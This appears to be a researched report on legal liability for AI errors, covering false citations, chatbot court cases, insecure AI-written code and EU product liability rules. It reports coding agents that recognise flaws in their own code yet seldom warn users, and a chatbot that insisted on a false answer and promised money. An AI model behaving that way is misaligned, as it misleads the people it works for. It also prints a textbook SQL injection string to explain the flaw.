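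A liable developer may be able to persuade a court to reduce the damages by showing contributory negligence, meaning that the claimant was also at fault. Mishcon de Reya cites the Statement's example of someone who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one is available. The Taskforce stresses that contributory negligence is "never a complete defence". Courts are less likely to find fault with people who use AI privately than with businesses. The defence also depends on what the claimant could have noticed, so it should be weak when the error was undetectable.

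### When a competent check would miss the error

Clyde & Co considers a doctor who reasonably relies on an AI tool that turns out to be wrong. The doctor will argue that they did not breach their duty. If the court agrees, the patient's claim against the doctor fails, and the patient has to claim against the tool's developer or supplier instead. Britain's product liability law may not help, since it applies to goods, which probably do not include chatbots. An error that nobody could reasonably have caught can therefore leave the victim with the loss.

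A doctor usually meets the standard of care by acting as a responsible body of doctors would, a rule known as the *Bolam* test. That body's opinion must also withstand logical analysis. A profession could not, for example, defend a habit of never opening cited sources merely by showing that the habit was common. When checking the output would not reveal an error, a court is likely to concentrate on the professional's earlier decisions. It can ask whether the professional had any evidence that the tool was reliable for this kind of work, and whether the client knew which parts of the work nobody had verified.

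Records matter because they show what the professional knew at the time. Clyde & Co advises doctors to write down why they used a chatbot, what prompt they entered, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. Reconstructing this later is unreliable because the same prompt may produce a different answer. According to Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce expects experts to rerun prompts as evidence. Repeated runs could show how often a tool makes a type of error, but they may not explain the particular error that caused the loss.

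#### How much checking is enough?

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. If a check costs *B*, the possible loss is *L* and the check reduces the chance of that loss by *p*, then skipping the check is negligent when

$$B < pL$$

English courts do not apply this formula, but they weigh similar factors. The table applies the formula to the consultancy's report, assuming 40 citations, staff time at $100 an hour and a possible loss of $40,000. The times are illustrative.

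| Check | Time | Cost | Worth doing if it cuts the chance of the loss by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for each title | 80 minutes | $133 | 0.3 percentage points |
| Find each quotation in its source | 4 hours | $400 | 1 point |
| Read the relevant part of each source | 20 hours | $2,000 | 5 points |
| Repeat the research to find omissions | 150 hours | $15,000 | 37.5 points |

If the model invents one citation in 200, there is an 18% chance that the report contains an invented source, so failing to search for the titles is very hard to defend. Whether the firm should read every source is less clear, but reading those on which the main conclusions depend would be a sensible compromise. Repeating all the research would be reasonable only if the AI were so unreliable that the firm should not have used it.

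The result changes with the stakes. When the client will use the report to make a $1 million investment that it could lose entirely, reading the sources is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of that loss by just 0.2 percentage points, and repeating the research is worthwhile if it cuts the chance by 1.5 points. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 similarly makes the level of verification depend on the tool and the task. This flexibility suits a profession with many kinds of work, but a firm may not learn how much checking was enough until a court rules.

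### Can a company expect users to check?

A company that shows AI answers to the public may argue that users could have checked them. Four rulings, two against the company and two in its favour, show that the outcome depends heavily on who was harmed and what they had to prove.

| Case | Model and statement | Warning | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Canada, 2024) | Chatbot on the airline's website; model supplier not identified | None that the tribunal relied on | Passenger overpaid for flights | Airline pays damages |
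| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia, US, 2025) | OpenAI's model and chatbot | Repeated warnings, which the reader knew about | None shown | OpenAI wins |
| Hangzhou Internet Court (China, decided in late 2025) | AI company's own chatbot | Notices in the app and user agreement | None shown | Company wins |
| Google AI Overviews (Munich, 2026) | Google's model and search page | None in the summary itself | Damage to two publishers' reputations | Injunction against Google |

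#### Air Canada

Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, and linked to a page that said they could not. Air Canada refused the discount. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and found negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relied. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it is a useful example because the company lost even though anyone who followed the link could easily have detected the error.

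English law would probably lead to the same result. According to Slaughter and May, the Taskforce thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements on a business's website as made by or for that business. The court should decide whether the business was negligent by looking at how people designed, tested and deployed the chatbot. The airline might have a claim against the chatbot's supplier, but the passenger does not have to identify that supplier.

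#### OpenAI

A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The journalist, who had seen OpenAI's warnings and had access to the real lawsuit, quickly established that the summary was false and did not publish it.

The Georgia court ruled in OpenAI's favour for several independent reasons. It found that a reasonable reader in these circumstances would not have taken the output as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI fell below the standard of a reasonable company, since OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about them, and that Walters had suffered no loss. The decision therefore only weakly supports the idea that a warning always protects a provider. OpenAI would have had a much harder case to defend if a reader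 had believed the story and cancelled a contract with Walters.

#### The Hangzhou chatbot

A user asked a Chinese company's chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan.

The court held that the offer did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and the company had not authorised it to make such promises. It treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. The company had to warn users clearly and take reasonable technical steps to improve accuracy, but did not have to guarantee that every answer was correct. The court found that the company had done enough and that the user had not shown any loss.

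In *Moffatt*, by contrast, the airline's chatbot answered a question about its own fares. A customer has more reason to trust a company about its own prices than a general chatbot about a university campus. The airline could also have checked a short list of fare rules far more easily than the Chinese company could have checked every possible answer.

#### Google

In January 2026 Google's AI Overviews linked two related German publishers to subscription scams and said that they often changed their names. The publishers complained in February, and another search eight days later produced a similar summary. On 28 May the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), granted an interim injunction against Google.

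Google tried to rely on the protection that German law gives search engines, which generally have to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not apply because the summaries were Google's own statements, with their own wording and structure and claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about other companies, did not mention the publishers. Citing a real source that does not support the claim is the hardest of the citation errors to spot.

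Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew that they should not trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could follow the links but held that a person who makes a statement is not normally excused because others can disprove it. It compared the summaries to newspaper headlines, which many people read without reading the article. The summaries were complete in themselves and gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

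The publishers did not have to prove fault or financial loss to get the injunction, and the court awarded no damages. Because Google had received a complaint in this case, the court left open whether Google has to check a summary only after a complaint. The ruling therefore does not mean that Google must pay for every false summary.

Google is appealing the ruling and says the case is about "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. German courts may be divided on the issue. Aveliq's *Google must own its AI Overview errors, court rules* reports that a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in early June, treating AI Overviews as another form of search result.

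### What a warning changes

A warning can protect a company against a reader who saw it and had good reason to doubt the answer, as in *Walters*. It does much less against the person described in the answer. However carefully the German publishers checked the summaries, they could not stop other people from believing them.

General warnings also do little to help users find errors, because "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to true and false answers. Users would know what to check if the system notified them that it could not find a cited study, or that a linked page does not mention the company in question. It would be fairer to expect users to act on a warning like that.

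In English law, a clear disclaimer can show that someone did not accept responsibility for a statement. The Taskforce thinks that a person who passes on information as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy. But courts can refuse to enforce unfair disclaimers. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor overlooked a defect in a modest house and tried to rely on a disclaimer against the buyer. The House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable, partly because buyers of such houses could seldom afford a second survey and so could not reasonably be expected to get one.

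Human review can both raise and lower legal risk when an AI-generated statement damages someone's reputation. Under the Taskforce's approach, a person who reviews AI output before it appears is more likely to count as its publisher. But Whittaker notes that several defences are unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no human has reviewed. A business that deliberately uses AI to publish to the public is likely to count as a publisher anyway, so it gains little by skipping review.

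### Treating AI like an employee

Schneier and Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI system as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their inaccuracies, so it should be liable when AI writes them. Otherwise companies would have a reason to replace careful workers with error-prone machines, which would cost less and free them from liability. They point to Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian musician whom a Google summary falsely identified as a sex offender. His lawsuit against Google is continuing.

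The argument about incentives is strong, but the comparison with employees is weaker than it seems. When an employee makes a mistake, the employer is usually liable in negligence only if the employee was careless. If AI were treated the same way, a claimant would still have to show that its work was careless. Courts have not settled what counts as a "careful" AI answer, which is one reason to examine the decisions of the people who built and deployed the system instead. Strict liability for every inaccurate answer would hold companies to a higher standard for AI than for people, and might lead them to withdraw tools that make fewer mistakes than people do.

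Schneier and Sanders also estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second. They apply the 10% error rate to five trillion searches a year, which assumes that every search produces a summary. The true number is lower, and they acknowledge that most of the errors are benign.

Their argument is stronger for public summaries than for professional work, because the effort of checking differs. If a million readers each spend a minute checking a summary, that takes almost 17,000 hours in total. Google could compare the summary with its sources once, as the Munich court observed. A consultancy's report has one client and perhaps 40 citations, and the consultancy charges for getting them right.

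### The consultancy's $40,000 refund

The client paid for a professional report, and the consultancy presented the false citation as part of its own work. The consultancy could have found the error with a single search. The client therefore has a good claim for breach of contract, and probably for negligence too, although it may not recover the whole fee if the rest of the report is sound. The consultancy could not avoid liability by blaming the AI or the analyst, or by pointing to a general warning on the provider's website.

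The consultancy is also unlikely to recover much from the provider. The contract makes the consultancy responsible for checking and caps any claim at $12,000. If the consultancy sued in negligence, the provider would argue that it never accepted responsibility for the report and that the consultancy's own failure to check caused the loss. The consultancy should expect to bear the $40,000 itself, unless it has insurance that covers the refund.

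Now suppose the study existed but did not support the claim. The consultancy would probably still lose if the report's main conclusion depended on the study, because a competent consultant would have read it. It would have a better defence if the study appeared in a minor footnote and only a specialist could have seen the problem.

If no reasonable check would have revealed the error, the consultancy might not have been negligent. The provider would still have its disclaimer and liability cap, so the loss would probably fall on the client, who had even less chance of finding the error. A client that wants to avoid this can ask the consultancy to guarantee the accuracy of its sources, which would make the consultancy liable however careful it had been. The consultancy would then have to decide whether a $40,000 fee was enough to cover that risk.

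## Security flaws in AI-written code

Code with a security flaw may work as intended for years, whereas anyone who looks up an invented citation can see that it is wrong. The consultancy's web form collected visitors' details correctly until an attacker typed something that no ordinary visitor would. The resulting $200,000 loss can also be hard to trace to one party, because several people and tools may have worked on the code before the attack.

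### How working code can be insecure

Suppose the form lets returning visitors see the details they entered by typing a reference code. The model's program inserts whatever the visitor types into a database query:

`SELECT * FROM visitors WHERE code = 'K7Q2'`

This returns one person's record. An attacker instead types `' OR '1'='1`, and the query becomes:

`SELECT * FROM visitors WHERE code = '' OR '1'='1'`

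Since 1 always equals 1, every record meets the condition and the database returns them all. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language the query is written in. The usual fix is a parameterised query, which sends the visitor's text separately from the command, so the database treats that text only as a value to look up.

A functional test checks whether a program does what its user asked for. Here, a tester would enter a valid code and expect one record, then an invalid code and expect none. The safe and unsafe versions both pass because they behave differently only when the input is hostile.

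Thorough testing for ordinary errors can still miss security flaws. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how one AI model, Kimi-K3, rebuilt a component that imports files. The model wrote its own tests, found and fixed a bug involving damaged files, and ended with 33 checks. Its code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests, because a malicious file could make the program create objects of the attacker's choosing. Code from two other models read the same files with a safer setting and passed every test.

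### What different checks find and miss

| Check | How it works | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | A person reads the code | Errors of logic, such as a missing permission check | Flaws outside the reviewer's expertise or in code they skim |
| Static analysis | A tool scans the code without running it | Known patterns, such as a query built from raw input | Rules specific to the business, and software the tool does not cover |
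| Security testing | A person or program attacks the running software | Flaws that an attacker can actually exploit | Any attack that nobody tries |

A static analysis tool would probably flag the consultancy's query. But Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of the research, that code can pass such a tool and still contain an exploitable flaw, partly because coverage varies between programming languages and rule sets.

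Security tests can also give different results for the same program. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a system that uses AI to write tests and attacks. When run on programs that an existing benchmark had already tested with expert-written attacks, the system's attacks marked more than twice as many programs as insecure. But they missed 164 insecure programs that the experts' attacks had caught, mostly because they did not check for passwords stored as plain text. A program that passes one agreed set of tests may therefore still be easy to attack.

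A deployer can also ask the model to review its own work. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs. GPT-6 Astra identified the specific flaw in 75.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64.2%. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about the flaw in its closing message in only 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

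Asking for a review therefore takes little effort and catches many flaws, though it misses a quarter to a third of them. In the economic model described earlier, this means a high *m* and a very low *k*. The researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so the figures do not measure how often a model raises false alarms about safe code.

### How often AI-written code is insecure

Several benchmarks now score function and security separately. *BaxBench* (2025) tests models on building the server side of 28 small web applications, each in 14 programming frameworks. *AutoBaxBuilder* produced a harder set of 40 applications, called AutoBaxBench.

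*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark built from features of real open-source projects. A human programmer had once written each feature insecurely, and an AI agent has to write it again without being warned of the danger. LSCBench, by Wu and colleagues, is a similar benchmark based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each vulnerability, the agent has to write a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project.

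| Benchmark | Tasks | Model | Code works | Code works and passes the security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 392 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% |
| AutoBaxBench | 560 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 36% |
| SusVibes | 186 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% |
| LSCBench (October 2026) | 450 | Claude Fable 5 | About 90% | 25.1% |
| LSCBench (October 2026) | 450 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |

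LSCBench shows that the fact that code works is weak evidence that it is secure, since about 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions failed the security tests. This does not mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure, because every LSCBench task contains a known trap and the researchers favoured difficult ones. The rows also do not show a trend over time, because the tasks and tests differ.

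When the prompt asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities", the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its functional score barely changed. Almost half of its working solutions were still insecure, but a deployer would find it hard to justify leaving out a one-sentence reminder. Security advice was less helpful to the older models that Zhao and colleagues tested, making their code safer but reducing their functional scores by about seven points.

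The models' success also depended on the type of flaw. Across the six models in LSCBench, 34.3% of attempts at tasks involving memory errors produced code that worked and was secure, compared with only 0.7% of attempts at tasks involving the exposure of private information. Memory errors can usually be fixed with a technical change near the faulty line. To protect private information, the model needs rules about who may see what, which the instructions did not include. The deployer knows these rules, or should, so it is reasonable to expect the deployer to state them.

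Better training can prevent some of the other flaws. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared two models' working solutions and found that the less secure model was less than half as likely to plan and test for hidden security risks. After they trained it to do both, its combined score for function and security on BaxBench rose by 6.9 points, and it also improved at general programming. When a deployer rents a closed model, only the provider can retrain it this way.

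### Developers with and without AI

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of how AI affects programmers, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave security-related tasks to 47 people, most of them students, and let 33 of them use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex. On a database task, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. Assistant users also tended to be more confident that their code was secure. After the researchers adjusted for experience and training, the overall difference in security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

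*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 professional developers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, then running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. On the harder task, Copilot raised the share of working solutions from 45% to 91%. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the developers knew the researchers would assess security.

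Only two developers deliberately mentioned security in their prompts. Afterwards, three of the 44 acknowledged that the code they had written with Copilot was insecure, and eight said the same of the code they had written alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o is well behind current models, so the study is better evidence of developers' habits than of what AI can do today.

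*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study based on interviews and observation of 15 professional engineers, suggests that flaws get through because engineers who use AI think about security mainly when they review code, rather than while they write it. If they skip the review, they may never think about security at all.

These results make negligence harder to prove from a flaw alone, because competent developers also write insecure code without AI. A claimant would have a stronger case if they showed that the developer skipped an ordinary precaution, such as running a security scanner.

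### Who pays after a breach

Visitors and regulators turn first to the business that ran the code, because it chose to collect the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk, and British law is similar. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax authority, the EU Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. However, the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and cannot escape liability merely because a criminal caused the leak. Victims must still prove damage, though a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough.

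That burden of proof matters when a flaw was hard to find. A consultancy that tested its form and kept the results could argue that it had done what the risk required. One that did no testing would have little evidence to offer the court, even if testing might have missed the flaw.

In the United States, visitors usually must show that the business was careless or broke a specific law, and that they suffered a concrete harm. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection regulator, can act against unreasonably poor security without proving that any particular visitor lost money.

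If a contractor built the form, the business can try to recover its loss from the contractor. It must show that the contractor broke the contract, that this breach let the attacker in, and that the contract does not exclude the loss. English law requires the contractor to use reasonable care and skill, but not to guarantee that the code is secure. If the contractor had promised in writing that the code contained no SQL injection flaws, the business could prove a breach by showing that the flaw was there, however carefully the contractor had worked.

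A claim against the model's provider is even harder because of the disclaimers and the limits on negligence claims described earlier. But the benchmarks show that insecure code is foreseeable, and the SecureVibe results suggest that providers could train models to write less of it. The provider could reply that the customer knew the risk and was better placed to test the finished program.

### When several people and tools edited the code

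To blame one party, a claimant has to establish which flaw the attacker used, who introduced it, and whether the breach would have happened anyway. Server logs may identify the flaw if the business kept them. A project's version history records who submitted each change, but it often does not show whether that person wrote the code or accepted it from an AI tool.

A practical way to find out when a flaw was introduced is to repeat the attack on each saved version. If it works on the version the contractor delivered, the flaw was there at delivery. If it works only after an employee asked an AI tool to redesign the page, the redesign introduced the flaw. Both sides should therefore keep a copy of the delivered code. Zhao and colleagues use much the same method to validate their benchmark, accepting a security test only if the old, vulnerable code fails it and the repaired code passes.

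AI coding tools sometimes repeat a security flaw that someone else introduced years earlier. For their main experiment, Sun and colleagues made 20 pairs of tasks from real software projects. The tasks in each pair were identical, except that in one of them similar code elsewhere in the project contained a flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was flawed. The average gap across five models was 35 percentage points, and warning the models not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

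Suppose the contractor's AI agent copied an unsafe query from the consultancy's old booking page. The contractor would blame the page, and the consultancy would reply that a competent contractor should have noticed the problem. The experiment gives a rough idea of how a court might weigh the contractor's argument. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 58% of the time near insecure code and 9% of the time near secure code, so about 84% of its failures near insecure code (49 of every 58) would not have happened if that code had been secure. Civil courts usually ask what is more likely than not, and on these figures the old page's insecure code probably caused the failure.

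The result could easily differ in another project. When the new program did not depend on the existing code, the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was only 12.5 points. If 40% of attempts failed near secure code and 52.5% failed near insecure code, the insecure code would explain only about 24% of the failures near it. Even when the existing code explains most of the failures, the contractor may still be at fault for not checking what its agent copied.

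The agents attributed 76.5% of the flaws to following similar code elsewhere in the project. This is a useful lead, but a model's account of its reasons may be inaccurate. Repeated trials with and without that existing code would be better evidence.

### Flaws that the agreed tests miss

*AI Deliverables and Liability*, an article by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises on technology contracts, proposes assigning responsibility to whoever controlled the risk. The contractor would be liable for a vulnerability "present in the code as delivered and tested". The customer would bear the risk if it used the code in an untested environment or changed it without retesting it.

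This is a sensible rule for most disputes. Using AI does not excuse the contractor for delivering the unsafe query, but the contractor should not have to pay if the consultancy later replaced a safe query with an unsafe one.

But the proposal does not say clearly who pays when the agreed tests could not reveal a flaw that was present at delivery. The contractor could argue that it met the contract because the code passed every acceptance test, which together determine whether the customer must accept the work. The customer could answer that the flaw was "present in the code as delivered". The proposal's general principle favors the customer, because it assigns the risks of producing the code to the contractor. But under the proposal, the contractor's work is also judged against the specifications and acceptance criteria, which the code may have met.

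The *AutoBaxBuilder* results suggest that such cases could be common. If the parties had agreed to use the benchmark's original tests, many programs that failed the newer attacks would have passed. The contract should therefore state what happens when somebody finds a flaw after acceptance. It could make the contractor liable for listed types of flaw for two years, whether or not the acceptance tests covered them. For types of flaw that nobody recognised at delivery, the contractor could agree to repair the code free of charge and pay towards other losses up to a separate limit.

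The proposal leaves ordinary defects under the contract's general liability cap, with repair as the first remedy, but allows a higher cap for data protection claims. The higher cap matters for a web form because repairing the code does not help people whose details have already leaked.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), an EU regulation adopted in 2024, covers connected devices and software sold in the EU. Its main duties fall on manufacturers, a term that includes any company that sells software under its own name, even if someone else wrote it.

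The CRA applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also cover products already on the market.

Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then:

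- assess security risks and design the product to deal with them;
- release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities;
- take appropriate care when they include other people's components, including free open-source code;
- keep a list of the product's components, test it regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay;
- provide security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

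The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the CRA, a manufacturer that ships code written by a model is as responsible for it as for code written by its staff. If the model adds a third-party library, the manufacturer must check that too.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act's ban on releasing products with known flaws does not cover a flaw that nobody has discovered, although the manufacturer may have failed to assess or test the product properly. Once the manufacturer learns of the flaw, it has to fix it. The Act also requires the manufacturer to keep looking for flaws, whereas an acceptance test is done once.

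The consultancy's form is probably outside the CRA, which generally excludes ordinary websites unless they support the functions of a product. If the contractor sold the same form as a downloadable plug-in, it would probably make the contractor a manufacturer. A coding tool that customers install on their computers is probably also a product, but the CRA requires its maker to secure the tool itself, not every program that customers write with it. Fines under the CRA do not compensate the victims of a breach. Whether victims can claim for lost data under product liability law is a separate question.

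### The consultancy's $200,000 breach

Suppose an employee asked the model for the form and put it online without any security test. SQL injection is one of the best-known flaws in web software, and a scanner would probably have found it. Asking the model for a review would have cost almost nothing. A $2,000 professional test would have been worth buying if it cut the chance of a $200,000 loss by more than one percentage point. The consultancy would struggle to show that its security was adequate. It could recover at most $12,000 from the provider, so it would bear at least $188,000 of the loss unless it had insurance.

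Now suppose a contractor used AI to build the form for $10,000 and delivered it with the same flaw. The consultancy has a good claim, but if the contract caps liability at the fee, it recovers $10,000 and bears the other $190,000. A separate $100,000 cap for data breaches would let it recover half its loss. The contractor could claim against its AI provider, but if it paid $200 a month for the tool and the provider's cap was a year's fees, it would recover at most $2,400.

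If no reviewer or tool could have recognised the flaw, the visitors could bear the loss, just as the client could bear the loss from an undetectable error in the report.

In all three cases, the consultancy could have reduced the damage without finding the flaw. If it had deleted visitors' details after a month instead of keeping them for a year, the attacker would have taken roughly a twelfth as many records. If the loss fell in proportion, it would have been about $17,000.

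## Product liability in the European Union

A victim who cannot prove carelessness may still have a claim if the law treats the AI system as a defective product. Product liability is a form of strict liability under which a manufacturer pays for the harm its defective product causes. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability directive and expressly covers software. It could help someone injured by an AI system, but it offers almost nothing for the consultancy's three losses.

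### When the new rules apply

The new directive covers products that reach the EU market, or that a business first puts into use there, from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. It does not mention software, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers any. The date of the injury does not matter, so if a model reached the market in November 2026 and injures someone in 2028, the old rules normally apply.

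A substantial change to the model can bring it under the new rules. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a change is "substantial" if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard or makes one worse. Software updates and an AI system's continued learning can both meet this test. EU guidance on product safety uses a similar test, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that it suits separate updates better than agents whose behaviour shifts gradually. Such an agent could become a new product without anyone being able to tell when the change occurred.

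The directive works through national legislation, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Their rules may be stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it allows. If a state is late, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. The courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the national wording permits, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay. Britain has left the EU, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the old directive.

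### Who counts as the manufacturer

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product whether customers install it or reach it over the internet. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, add that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So does a business that sells the system under its own name, even if it wrote none of the software. *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French AI publication ActuIA, warns companies that sell AI agents under their own brand about this rule.

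Suppose a small firm builds an app on a large provider's general-purpose model and sells it under its own name. The app tells people how much of their medicine to take. It tells one user to take double the correct dose, and the user ends up in hospital and loses €100,000 in treatment costs and earnings. The firm is the manufacturer of the app, and the provider is the manufacturer of a component. The user can claim from the provider as well as the firm if the model was defective and made the app defective. The provider is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the app's design, for example because the firm had removed a step in which the model asked for the patient's weight.

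Most deployers are not manufacturers. A hospital that only uses the app is not liable to the patient under the directive, though it may be liable in negligence. A deployer becomes a manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's system outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the result or puts it to use.

Fine-tuning, or further training on the deployer's own data, could be such a modification. But a modification stays within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service may therefore struggle to pass responsibility to the customer. A provider that only lets people download its model has a better argument that the modification was outside its control. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection with other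 products merely by making it technically possible, and the same reasoning might apply to modifications.

The directive exempts developers of free, open-source software who work outside any commercial activity. If the app firm had built on a free model from a university, the user could probably have claimed only from the firm. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This helps victims more with physical goods than with online services, which may have no importer or representative.

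### Which losses count

The directive entitles only individuals to compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. An insurer that has paid the victim can take over the claim.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The consultancy's $40,000 refund for the false citation | No | Businesses lost money, and nobody suffered injury or damage |
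| The $30,000 copyright award | No | Infringement is not one of the listed kinds of damage |
| The leak of visitors' details, costing $200,000 | Not for the leak itself | Data protection law covers leaks |
| Family photographs that a defective AI agent deletes | Yes, if getting them back costs money | The owner did not use them for work |
| Injury from a defective dosing app | Yes | The claim includes lost earnings |

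The directive covers lost money only if the loss results from one of the listed kinds of damage. The app's user can claim lost earnings because they result from an injury. A consumer whose AI agent sends the same sum to a fraudster has suffered pure economic loss, which the directive does not cover. JPMorgan, which ActuIA cites, leaves such losses with the customer.

EU product liability law limits claims for data used for work more than claims for other property used for work. If a defective robot vacuum cleaner breaks a laptop, the owner can claim for the laptop unless they used it only for work. If a defective program wipes the laptop's files, the owner cannot claim for any file they used for work, even if they also used it privately. A self-employed photographer could claim for lost family pictures but not for a lost portfolio. If a free backup exists, there may be no financial loss to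 claim.

The web form is less straightforward than the other two failures because the visitors are individuals. Under the recitals, leaked data is distinct from destroyed data, but psychological harm counts as an injury if it is a medically recognised condition that affects the person's general health. A visitor who became ill in this way after the leak might have a claim. The consultancy could then be liable as the manufacturer because it developed the form for its own use, and the attacker's crime would not reduce what it owed.

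#### Is a wrong answer only information?

Providers may argue that their models supply information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The EU Court of Justice held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product.

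A general chatbot's wrong answer about horseradish looks much like the newspaper's advice, which the court treated as separate from the printed paper. The dosing app is different because its whole purpose is to work out doses. The recitals also list AI systems among the software that can cause damage when it runs. The app's user therefore has a good argument, but courts will have to settle the point.

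The same problem affects code. The recitals exclude "the mere source code of software", so the provider of a coding model could argue that it supplied only text and the consultancy turned the text into a product by running it. The consultancy would reply that the model is itself a product.

### Proving the defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, regardless of what the particular victim expected. The test takes account of foreseeable use, including some careless use, such as the directive's recitals' example of a machine operator who loses concentration. It is just as foreseeable that someone will stop double-checking an app after it has been right 200 times.

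Providers tell users in their terms to verify every answer, but a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the recitals of the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, although the firm and the provider hold most of the evidence. Once the victim has presented a plausible case, the court must order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require them to compile new documents and present technical material in an understandable form. It can also protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who attends a hearing. The defendants can also ask for the victim's records, such as the conversation with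 the app.

A court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Such rules could include some duties under the AI Act. The presumption also applies to an "obvious malfunction", for which the recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An AI model's error, such as a wrong dose stated confidently, is rarely that obvious.

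The rule for complex cases is likely to help AI claimants most. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, or that the defect is a likely cause of the damage. The recitals list machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty and do not require the claimant to explain how the system works.

How much this helps depends on the country, since some national courts normally demand a high degree of probability. The coding experiment described earlier suggested that existing insecure code caused about 84% of the model's failures near that code. A court that demands near-certainty might find this evidence insufficient, but it should be enough to show a likely cause. The manufacturer can still rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

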